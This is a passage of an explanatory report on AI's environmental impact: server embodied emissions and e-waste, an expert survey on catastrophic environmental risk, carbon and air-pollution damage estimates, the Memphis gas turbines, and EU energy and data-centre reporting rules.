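Embodied emissions per working hour = total embodied emissions ÷ (hours in service × utilisation)

The eight-chip Google server described earlier has embodied emissions of about 5.5 tonnes. At the utilisation rates that Smith and colleagues assume, 20% for inference and 80% for training, that gives the following emissions per working hour:

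| Time in service | 20% utilisation | 80% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1,046 g | 262 g |
| Six years | 523 g | 131 g |

The highest figure for the same server is eight times the lowest. Published studies differ in the same way. An earlier assessment of BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, assumed that cards last six years at 85% utilisation and attributed 3.6 tonnes of embodied emissions to the model's training. Falk and colleagues assumed three years at 100% utilisation and got 5.8 tonnes.

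A shorter life also makes hardware a larger part of a server's total emissions. If the Google server runs for three years instead of six, its embodied share rises from 11% to 19% on the average grid mix, and from 24% to 39% after crediting Google's clean-power purchases.

Developers who build on other people's models must also decide whether to count the original models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of Portuguese language models, estimates the metals used up in its own training. Including the three existing models it started from increases the total roughly a hundredfold. Each developer can reasonably count only its own work, but then someone else has to count the original models.

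These choices don't change how much pollution the factories and mines cause. Keeping servers longer reduces it if the operator buys fewer new ones.

### How much becomes waste

The standard forecast of AI's electronic waste is still an early one, *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They modelled how much computing generative AI would need, converted it into servers and estimated when companies would discard them. They projected a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of waste between 2020 and 2030. *E-Waste-Bench*, a November 2026 paper on sorting old data-centre equipment, still uses that range.

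Press coverage focused on the fastest-growing scenario, in which waste rises about a thousandfold, from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. One of the researchers called the 5-million-tonne total a "worst-case" scenario in Physics World's *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn*. Even 2.5 million tonnes would be about 3% of the 82 million tonnes of electronic waste the United Nations expects worldwide in 2030.

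Sales figures suggest that the worst case of 2.5 million tonnes of waste in 2030 is far too high. NVIDIA sold a little over a million AI cards in each quarter of 2025, according to the data that Morand and colleagues use. An eight-card server weighs about 130 kg, so a year's sales of about four million cards would make roughly 65,000 tonnes of servers. If servers last three years, companies will discard in 2030 the ones they buy in 2027. Purchases in 2027 would have to be nearly 40 times the 2025 level to produce that much waste. Other companies' chips, network equipment and cooling systems would account for only part of the difference.

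The assumed lifetime of servers matters especially when the industry is growing. If companies double their purchases every year and keep servers for three years, the waste in 2030 comes from 2027's purchases. If they keep them for six years, it comes from 2024's, which are an eighth as large. Much of that difference is a delay, because the newer servers still become waste after 2030.

Evidence on how long AI chips actually last is mixed. *From FLOPs to Footprints* assumes one to three years, partly because failures in a supercomputer with 18,688 NVIDIA chips clustered around 2.8 years. But some of those failures were repairable, and Schneider and colleagues assume six years for Google's chips. Not all retired cards become waste. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that data centres replace many graphics cards after about three years and that second-hand buyers take them, and its title describes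 running a large language model on $60 cards. Wang and colleagues estimate that longer use, reuse and recycling could cut the waste by 16–86%.

### What an energy-only list leaves out

*Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021) found that most research on AI's footprint neglected hardware production and disposal. DeepMind's and MIT's taxonomies mention more than energy. A taxonomy that mentions only energy points assessors to data centres and power plants rather than to mines, chip factories and scrapyards.

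The people affected are often different too. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how richer countries that import raw materials shift the burden of extraction mainly to lower-income ones. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists electronic waste as a potential AI risk for Africa, where millions of people work in informal recycling. Its example is the Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana, which took in all kinds of electronics, so the example doesn't show how much of the waste came from AI.

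An energy-only list can also make a harmful trade-off look like a pure gain. Suppose an operator replaces the Google server after three years with a more efficient one that does the same work. The new server adds another 5.5 tonnes of embodied emissions. Over the next three years, the old one would have emitted about 23 tonnes on the average grid mix, or 8.5 tonnes after crediting clean power. To break even on carbon, the new server has to use 24% less electricity in the first case and 65% less in the second. If it uses 40% less, total emissions fall in the first case but rise in the second. Both cases require a second set of metals and chips, but an assessor who counts only electricity would record a 40% improvement.

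## Could AI's environmental harm count as catastrophic?

AI's environmental harm could count as catastrophic by 2030 if the threshold is $100 billion of damage and the total includes damage that emissions before 2030 cause decades later. It is very unlikely to kill a million people or devastate a continent by then. In a large expert survey from June 2026, any of these outcomes counted as catastrophic. The experts put the probability of an environmental catastrophe from AI at 12% on average, even with reasonable efforts to prevent one. They gave the same probability for a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

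### What 272 experts estimated

In the survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries considered the 24 subdomains of MIT's AI Risk Repository, including environmental harm. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

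Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew well. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, so 12 points on the top level meant a 12% chance of catastrophe. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately left these efforts vague.

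The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks. The 17% for environmental harm is from the trade news site PPC Land.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

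With mitigation, environmental harm is level with weapons only because experts expected mitigation to reduce it less. The paper notes that high risks may fall further simply because they have further to fall. But competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to rush, started at almost the same level as environmental harm and fell about twice as far. One expert was pessimistic because large models and heavy infrastructure will keep consuming energy and straining resources, which explains why the harm would persist but not how it would become catastrophic.

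Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. In such a small group, a few very worried people can raise the average substantially. If four of the 34 had given a 60% chance of catastrophe and the other 30 had averaged 5.6%, the overall average would still be 12%. Even for weapons and cyberattacks, where 84 people claimed expertise, the 95% confidence interval for the business-as-usual figure runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The order of the risks rated at 11% and 12% therefore means very little.

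Experts on the full panel also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. The fifth-placed risk was chosen by 21.6%, and environmental harm ranked below that, so at most about a fifth of the panel chose it. The paper suggests that specialists may worry more than others about their own subject, which would fit this result.

The experts' written comments show how differently they understood the question. One called environmental harm a top risk because it is already severe without AI, AI adds significantly to it, and nobody is likely to tackle it in the current political situation. Another considered insurers extremely vulnerable because natural disasters are changing too fast for their risk models. Both comments make sense as descriptions of climate change, but AI causes only a small part of it. An expert who considered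 all of climate change would give a much higher probability than one who considered only AI's contribution.

A dissenting expert stood by an earlier judgement after seeing the other answers. This expert argued that the harm stays minor or moderate in companies with strong environmental governance and efficient infrastructure, and becomes severe only where such controls are weak. That may be true of each company, but the emissions of many well-run companies can add up to a large total.

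The paper describes its percentages as averages of expert belief, which nobody has calibrated against real events. It also notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Co-author Peter Slattery told MIT's business school that the results show what experts think is "worth paying attention to now" (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). The results are better evidence of what concerns experts than of a one-in-eight chance of disaster.

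### How much harm is a catastrophe?

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, defined each level of severity for ten kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. A financial loss of $100 billion was therefore enough for a risk to count as catastrophic, even if few people died and no ecosystem collapsed.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
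|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Major long-term effects, up to severe damage to an ecosystem |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, up to irreversible habitat damage |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Devastation of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |

The financial threshold of $100 billion is far easier to reach than the others. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million to $14 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, $100 billion equals 7,000 to 10,000 deaths, about a hundredth of the survey's threshold for deaths. It is also less than 0.1% of annual world economic output, but the survey labels this level of loss "economic collapse", so experts who relied on the label would have required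 a far worse disaster than the dollar figure implies.

The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. They didn't change the level below, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit no category, and one expert asked which to choose.

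Experts also interpreted the time period differently. Some who commented on fraud and cyberattacks treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Others may have pictured a single disaster. The difference matters a great deal for carbon emissions, because their damage builds up gradually.

### What AI's carbon would cost

All the world's data centres are forecast to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 378 million tonnes. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts climate damage at $190 a tonne, so a simple estimate of the total damage is about $72 billion.

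That is one year's damage from all data centres, including those that do no AI work. The survey question covered only AI, but over five years. The table gives results for different choices, assuming that electricity use rises in a straight line from 2025 to 2030. "AI only" uses the estimate by Aczel and colleagues that AI's share of data centre electricity will grow from about 20% to 40%. "AI-focused sites" uses the larger share implied by the IEA's figures.

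| What the estimate includes | Electricity (TWh) | CO₂ (million tonnes) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, 2030 | 378 | 151 | $29 billion |
| All data centres, 2030 | 945 | 378 | $72 billion |
| AI only, 2026–2030, at 0.2 kg per kWh | 1,320 | 264 | $50 billion |
| AI only, 2026–2030 | 1,320 | 528 | $100 billion |
| AI-focused sites, 2026–2030 | 1,840 | 736 | $140 billion |
| All data centres, 2026–2030 | 3,820 | 1,528 | $290 billion |

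Over five years, the damage from AI's emissions is almost exactly at the survey's threshold for catastrophic harm, so small changes in the assumptions determine whether it counts as catastrophic. If making the hardware accounts for another tenth of total emissions, the damage rises to about $111 billion. If data centres use electricity that is half as polluting, it falls to $50 billion. Both estimates for 2030 alone fall in the gap between the survey's severe and catastrophic levels.

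The price per tonne matters just as much. The EPA's $190 covers worldwide damage to health, farming, property and energy use over nearly three centuries. The EPA discounts future damage by about 2% a year, because people usually value a loss far in the future less than the same loss today. With a discount rate of 2.5%, its figure falls to $120 a tonne, and AI's five-year total to $63 billion. With a rate of 1.5%, they rise to $340 and $180 billion. Measurement can't settle which rate is right, because the choice depends largely on how much weight to give people who aren't yet born.

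Most of this damage will also happen long after 2030. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over the next five years. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2029 will have done almost none of its damage by the end of 2030. On a strict reading, then, AI's carbon emissions can't cause anything close to $100 billion of harm within the survey's period. They reach that level only if the estimate counts harm as soon as it becomes unavoidable.

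By this calculation, an expert who counted all future damage from AI's emissions would probably have judged a total of $100 billion more likely than not, and one who counted only damage before 2030 would have put the probability near zero. The average answer of 12% suggests that most experts did not count all future damage. They may have imagined a sudden but less likely event, such as a regional water crisis, or given a number that reflected how concerned they were.

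The estimated number of deaths from AI's contribution to climate change remains below the survey's threshold even when counted over a much longer period. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death by 2100, mostly from heat. At that rate, AI's emissions from 2026 to 2030 would cause about 119,000 deaths over the century, and emissions from all data centres would cause about 345,000. Bressler assumed high future emissions and about 4°C of warming by 2100. With less warming, each tonne would cause fewer deaths.

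### Deaths and illness from air pollution

Air pollution does damage much sooner than carbon dioxide does. Power plants that burn coal or gas emit nitrogen oxides, and coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide. In the air, these gases form fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs, which raises their risk of asthma attacks, heart disease and early death. Data centres add to this pollution when they run diesel backup generators.

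Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the health effects in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024). They estimated emissions from power plants, generators and chip factories, used a US government model to work out where the pollution would travel, and then applied medical research on how exposure affects health. They found that by around the end of the decade, American data centres could cause up to 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year, at a total cost of more than $20 billion.

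Five years at that rate would mean 6,500 deaths and $100 billion in costs. That would reach the survey's financial threshold, but with less than 1% of the deaths needed to reach its other threshold. Most of the $20 billion a year is the value that economists assign to the deaths, so the death and cost figures describe nearly the same harm. The full $100 billion probably doesn't count as a "financial loss", because nobody actually pays most of it.

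The estimate covers only the United States and includes data centres that do no AI work. Pollution from each kilowatt-hour probably kills more people in countries such as India, where more of the electricity comes from coal and more people live near the power plants. But the annual death toll would have to be about 150 times the American estimate to reach a million deaths in five years. The American estimate could also be too high if power plants become cleaner.

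National totals don't show who bears the health costs. Han and colleagues calculate that the cost per household could be 200 times as high in the worst-affected communities as in the least affected. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Even if the backup generators there emit only a tenth of what their permits allow, Han and colleagues put the health costs at $220 million to $300 million a year, some of them in other states.

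Waste heat may add to the harm near data centres. PPC Land cites a 2026 study in which the land surface warmed by about 2°C on average after a data centre opened. But surface temperature includes hot roofs and car parks, so the air nearby may warm much less.

### The gas turbines around Memphis

The best-known dispute over air pollution from AI is about xAI's data centres in and near Memphis, Tennessee. The company opened its Colossus site in 2024, in a former factory close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry and high rates of asthma. The local grid couldn't supply enough power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025, aerial photographs showed up to 35 of them, and none had an air permit.

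The legal argument was about whether xAI's turbines needed a permit. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment, which it could exempt for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, representing the civil rights group NAACP, replied that federal law has no such exemption for turbines of this size. A permit would have required xAI to install pollution controls before switching on the turbines. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. In January 2026 the EPA made clear in a new rule that portable or temporary use does not exempt turbines from permits.

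The two sides also disagreed about the pollution itself. The estimate of 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is based on what the turbines could emit according to their specifications, not on measured emissions. The city of Memphis tested the air in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The law centre objected that the tests covered only two days and left out ozone, a lung irritant that forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight and that was already a problem in Memphis. Two days of testing can't rule out a long-term effect, and the emissions estimate doesn't show how much pollution people breathed.

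xAI had also installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its larger Colossus 2 site. Mississippi's regulators, too, treated the turbines as temporary at first. A company that can choose between several states and counties can build where officials interpret the rules most leniently, even though wind carries the pollution across the border.

No plausible estimate of the harm around Memphis comes near the survey's catastrophic level. If the turbines caused a few deaths a year, the harm would rank as "substantial", the middle of the five levels. For families nearby, though, the risk may be much greater than any other environmental risk from AI, and they get little of the benefit. A framework that includes only global catastrophes would exclude this case.

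### When AI changes what other people do

The estimates so far cover AI's direct footprint, which is also the main focus of the survey's definition of environmental harm, taken from MIT's Repository. But the most plausible ways for AI to cause a much larger disaster are indirect.

Schön and colleagues call such dangers "systemic environmental risks". They define these as harms that arise mainly from AI's integration into society, the economy and infrastructure, and that spread from one sector to another. Feedback can make the harms grow out of proportion to their cause, and some may be irreversible.

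Their framework has three levels. The first is structural conditions that make harm more likely, such as the power of a few large companies, weak regulation and secrecy about how systems work. The second is mechanisms that amplify and spread the harm, such as rebound effects and path dependence, in which an early choice becomes too difficult to change. The third is the observable damage that results, including depleted resources and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

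Farming gives an idea of how this could happen, regardless of how much electricity the AI uses. Suppose a few companies supply the AI advice that most of a region's farmers rely on, and their systems all recommend the same high-yield crop. Farmers buy machinery to suit it and stop passing on what they know about other crops. A new disease could then destroy most of the region's harvest at once, whereas a region with more varied crops would lose only part of its harvest.

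The evidence for this kind of risk is mostly qualitative. Schön and colleagues reviewed existing literature without a systematic search protocol, and one author selected the sources. They illustrated the framework with case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste management, each based on two interviews, which they say can't show how common the effects are. The work gives good reasons to look for systemic harm but no way to estimate its probability, so it can neither support nor refute the survey's 12%.

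Rebound effects are easier to put into numbers. Suppose AI plans better routes for delivery vans and cuts the fuel used per parcel by 20%. If deliveries get cheaper and customers order 10% more, total fuel use falls by only 12%. If they order 25% more, the saving disappears, and beyond that, AI increases total fuel use.

AI's own history may be an example. Şimşek's *Information is Physical* cites research by Clément Morand, Anne-Laure Ligozat and Aurélie Névéol on model training from 2013 to 2023. Chips and algorithms became much more efficient, yet the energy use and environmental impacts of training rose exponentially, even after allowing for cleaner electricity. The researchers interpret this as a rebound effect, and Şimşek agrees. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Developers also built bigger models because these performed better and investors were willing to pay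 for them. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much training would have happened if chips had not improved.

Oil and gas extraction could have an even larger effect. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that a partnership with Microsoft on cloud computing and data analysis could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if all of the extra output were oil, burning it would emit about 8 million tonnes a year. About twenty projects of that size would match the lower estimate of AI's direct emissions in 2030.

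That comparison assumes that every extra barrel adds to the oil the world burns. But more supply lowers the price, so some other producers pump less and customers buy a little more. If half of the new oil replaces oil from elsewhere, the effect on emissions is half as large. ExxonMobil's figure was also a company target for a set of digital tools, of which AI was only a part. Oil companies also use AI to find methane leaks, which reduces emissions. Nobody has published a reliable worldwide estimate of the net effect, but it could easily be larger than the emissions from data centres.

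### Emissions that AI could avoid

Indirect effects can also help the climate. Şimşek describes AI systems that forecast wind and solar power, which lets grid operators keep fewer fossil-fuel plants in reserve. Others adjust heating and cooling in buildings, shorten transport routes, or help farmers irrigate only when crops need it. Researchers also use AI to search for better battery materials. If enough people adopted such tools, the emissions saved could be several times AI's own.

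The IEA estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that existing AI applications could prevent about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year by 2035, or roughly 5% of energy-related emissions. That is more than four times the roughly 300 million tonnes that the report's main scenario projects for all data centres that year. The estimate assumes that companies and governments adopt the applications widely, which would require better data, more digital skills and fewer regulatory obstacles. The IEA warned that nothing currently guarantees this, and that rebound effects could reduce the savings. But the estimate also excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring about.

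The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 in only three areas: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. For much of this saving, they assume that AI will make low-carbon products better and cheaper, so that people switch to them sooner. The food saving, for example, depends on AI helping to develop alternative proteins that many people will choose over meat. This is possible, but it depends as much on taste, prices and farm policy as on AI.

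| Estimate for 2035 | Emissions avoided a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes | Wide adoption of applications that already exist |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes | AI speeds up the switch to low-carbon products in three areas |

Neither estimate is a forecast, but both could be far too high and the savings would still offset data centres' emissions. About a fifth of the IEA's potential saving, or just under a tenth of the low end of Stern's range, would be enough to offset 300 million tonnes from data centres. But some of the savings would have happened without AI, through ordinary software or because clean technology was getting cheaper. AI should get credit only for the difference it makes, which is very hard to measure.

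Treating AI as a single technology whose benefits justify its environmental harm is also misleading. Most of the climate applications that Şimşek lists use machine learning to analyse data and make predictions, an approach well established before ChatGPT. The recent growth in data centres comes mainly from large generative models and the services built on them. A country could therefore get much of the benefit in forecasting and grid management without most of the new electricity demand. This argument is weaker for scientific research, where large general-purpose models now contribute to discoveries that smaller, specialised systems might not make alone.

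Even a large net saving in emissions might not change the survey's result, because MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely AI was to cause each level of harm without mentioning benefits. One expert objected to this in comments on unemployment, pointing out that a million programmers out of work for a year would count as a $100 billion catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing. Likewise, if AI caused 528 million tonnes of emissions by 2030 and helped others avoid a billion, it would reduce emissions overall, but an expert who followed the question's wording could still call the harm catastrophic.

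## What must be reported under European Union law?

EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to record how much energy their models use. It also requires operators of larger data centres to report each site's electricity use, water use and waste heat every year. Authorities can see both records, but the public sees only totals and averages for data centres, and nothing from the model records unless a developer chooses to publish it. These requirements come from separate laws, so neither record shows the water use or carbon emissions of a particular model.

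### Energy in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, to keep technical documentation. The provider must give it to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises such models) or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's known or estimated energy consumption, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains. The annex does not mention water, emissions or hardware manufacturing.

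A provider that doesn't know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, but such an estimate can be very rough. If training took 10²⁵ operations on NVIDIA H100 chips, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw 700 watts, the chips would have used about 3.9 GWh at an average of 50% of that speed, or 6.5 GWh at 30%. Neither figure includes cooling or the rest of the server. The SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the duties on AI companies meagre.

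The Act allows the Commission to set a common method for these calculations. In spring 2026, the Commission was still gathering evidence through a consultation that closed on 15 May. The results may also be used to develop an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026).

A provider doesn't have to write the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 21 GWh. At the same efficiency, training an open model just under the threshold could use about 5.5 GWh, four times as much as GPT-3, and the provider wouldn't have to record the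 figure. Outsiders can measure how much energy an open model uses when it runs, but they can't repeat its training to measure the energy that took.

The energy duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or to control water supplies. An online guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes and reports that none of them rolled back a duty already in force, so the energy duty still stands.

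### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives providers a standard way to meet the documentation duty. Its Transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which has fields for:

- the length of training and the number of operations it took
- the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours
- the methods behind these figures
- the number of operations needed for a benchmark task in everyday use, such as generating a set amount of text

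The last of these is a measure of computing, not energy. According to the Code, this is because energy in everyday use depends partly on hardware that the provider may not control. That is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but much less so for a chatbot whose developer chooses or rents the hardware. Google has measured the energy its own chatbot uses. Everyday use accounts for most AI computing, so the form collects energy figures only for the smaller part.

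Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model", without limiting it to training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal and technical analysis, argues for reading the Act to include everyday use as well. The Code partly covers this use by collecting the benchmark figure, but officials would still need to know the hardware and the number of users to calculate the energy consumed.

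The form has no fields for water, emissions or electronic waste, and a provider doesn't have to name the data centre it used. Only the AI Office and national authorities can ask for the energy section. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form, but not the energy section. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing what they document but doesn't require it.

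Providers can also leave out the training figure and state what is missing instead, if they can't estimate it because a supplier of computing or hardware has withheld critical information. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called this exemption a major loophole that violates the Act, in a letter to the Commission that Bertuzzi (2025) reported. His case is strong, because the Act already allows providers to estimate missing energy data from computing, and the same form requires them to record their computing. A provider with enough information to do that could nearly always make a rough estimate of its energy use. The Commission nevertheless judged the Code adequate a few days after the letter.

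Signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Both must still document their models' energy use, but they can choose their own format.

### Standards, voluntary codes and serious incidents

The Act's other environmental provisions are weaker or apply only in unusual cases. Article 40 requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for ways to document and improve resource use. These should cover the "consumption of energy and of other resources" by high-risk systems over their lifetimes, and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. According to the SDIA, the Commission rushed out a request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards. By August 2028 the Commission must review progress on energy-efficient models and consider whether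 binding measures are necessary.

The AI Act doesn't require providers of high-risk systems to record energy use. Their technical documentation covers the computing resources they used to develop and test the system, but they don't have to calculate how much electricity this took.

Article 95 of the AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for all kinds of AI systems. These codes can cover assessing and reducing a system's effect on the environment, for example through efficient programming and training.

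The Act's definition of a "serious incident" also includes serious harm to the environment, alongside deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days. Providers of models with systemic risk report theirs to the AI Office.

This duty will rarely cover environmental harm from running AI, because a serious incident must result from an incident or malfunction. If an AI system that controls valves at a waterworks fails and releases chlorine that kills fish in a river, its provider may have to report it. There is no malfunction when a data centre drains a river in normal operation. The duty for high-risk systems will also have little effect for some time, since the 2026 amendments delayed the main rules for listed uses until December 2027 and those for AI in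 regulated products until August 2028.

### What data centres must report

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres whatever their computers are used for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the detailed rules, which apply to data centres whose installed computing equipment has a nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. About fifty large AI servers, at 10 kilowatts each, would reach that threshold. Data centres in the EU used about 68 TWh of electricity in 2024, and the IEA expects them to use 114 TWh in 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

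Operators had to report for the first time by 15 September 2024. The deadline is now 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year. They send their figures to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. The main indicators are:

- total energy use, with separate figures for computing equipment and backup generators
- total water input, and how much of it is drinking water
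- waste heat that someone outside the site reuses, and its temperature
- renewable energy, divided into certificates, power purchase contracts and on-site generation
- the types of refrigerant in the cooling equipment
- floor area, computing and storage capacity, and data traffic

The database uses these figures to calculate PUE, WUE and the shares of renewable energy and reused heat. It bases WUE on the water that enters the site, so a site with cooling towers will have a higher WUE here than in a company report that counts only the water that evaporates. The database does not cover the water used at power plants, emissions or the impact of making the servers.

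Operators do not have to report AI separately from other work. They classify each site by business model: one company's own data centre, a building where customers install their own servers, or one where customers rent the servers too. Server capacity is measured with the SERT benchmark, which tests processors, memory and storage but not AI accelerators. The operator of a site full of accelerators could therefore report modest computing capacity but very high electricity use.

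Only about a third of operators had submitted complete data, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*. Some of the others still followed the rules, because in the first round an operator could omit its total energy, water and renewable figures if it gave technical reasons. Even lawful omissions make the published totals less reliable, particularly if operators of inefficient sites are more likely to omit data.

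### The dispute over confidentiality

The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their own data centres, including energy and water use, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. But the regulation made under it requires the Commission and member states to keep every figure for an individual site confidential, on the grounds that disclosure would affect commercial interests. In effect, the directive's exception now covers all site-level figures in the database.

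The public can see the number of reporting sites, their total electricity and water use, and their average efficiency, for each country and for the whole EU. National averages by type or size appear only if at least three data centres are in the category. The top size category covers everything above 10 megawatts, so it would group a 12-megawatt site with one as large as xAI's Colossus 2. A town worried about its water supply can't use these figures to find out how much water a nearby data centre uses.

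Operators' energy data can be commercially sensitive. If a competitor knew that a site had 10 megawatts of installed equipment and that the equipment used 35 GWh in a year, it could work out that the site ran at about 40% of its nominal power, which might reveal spare capacity or the loss of a large customer. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* also cites commercial sensitivity as a difficulty. The case for confidentiality is much weaker for water use, which reveals less about a site's customers and matters more to its neighbours.

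The blanket rule is also open to legal challenge. The EU's directive on access to environmental information normally requires authorities to weigh the public interest in each case. It also doesn't let them withhold information on emissions into the environment on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Fuel burned in a site's backup generators is closely related to such emissions. Electricity from the grid is harder to link to them, since the pollution comes from somebody else's power station.

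### Energy and water labels

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would make some information about individual sites public. The database would produce an electronic label each year for every data centre that has to report. Smaller sites and those under construction could join voluntarily, and defence sites would be exempt. The first labels would be due by 15 August 2027.

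Each label has separate grades for energy and water, from A to G. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, gives an A for a PUE of up to 1.15, a D for between 1.35 and 1.5, and a G for above 1.9. For water, an A requires at most 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, and a G means more than 1.00. A second draft in July kept these scales, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). A site that used Google's worldwide average of 1.15 litres would get a G for water, even if evaporative cooling helped it get an A for energy.

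The draft also changed the confidentiality rule so that anything on the label could be published. This is an improvement for people who live near a data centre, but both grades are based on ratios, so a small site and one a hundred times its size can get the same grade for water while taking very different amounts from the local supply.

The energy grade can also fall when a data centre uses less energy. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours for computing and 200 for cooling and other overheads, which gives it a PUE of 1.2 and a grade of B. New servers then do the same work with 700 kilowatt-hours, and the overheads stay the same. Total use falls by a quarter, but the PUE rises to 1.29 and the grade drops to C.

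Renewable energy is another weak point. A guarantee of origin is a certificate that a power plant receives for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity and can sell separately from the electricity. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, criticised how the scheme treats these certificates. Under the July draft, the basic renewable figure can include certificates from any connected electricity market area, without matching the hours when the data centre used power. A German site could therefore use certificates for solar power generated in France in July to count its electricity use on a windless January night as renewable. The draft also has a stricter indicator for electricity from new plants that is generated when the site uses it, but the label shows this figure separately.

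*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) sets out a different complaint, from the technology industry's Computer and Communications Industry Association. Geography does matter, since a site in southern Spain needs more cooling than an identical one in Finland. The March draft proposed an accompanying document giving context for the figures, including the local climate, but a buyer who compares only the letter ratings may not read it.

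The scheme can take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within two months. That period ended around 21 November, but either institution can extend it by another two months. In early December there was no clear public report of the outcome.

The labels would set no minimum level of performance. The Commission is consulting separately on minimum standards until 14 December 2026 and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal may arrive before the study ends. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes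 a leaked draft agreement to speed up this expansion, with voluntary environmental commitments.

### One model in a rented data centre

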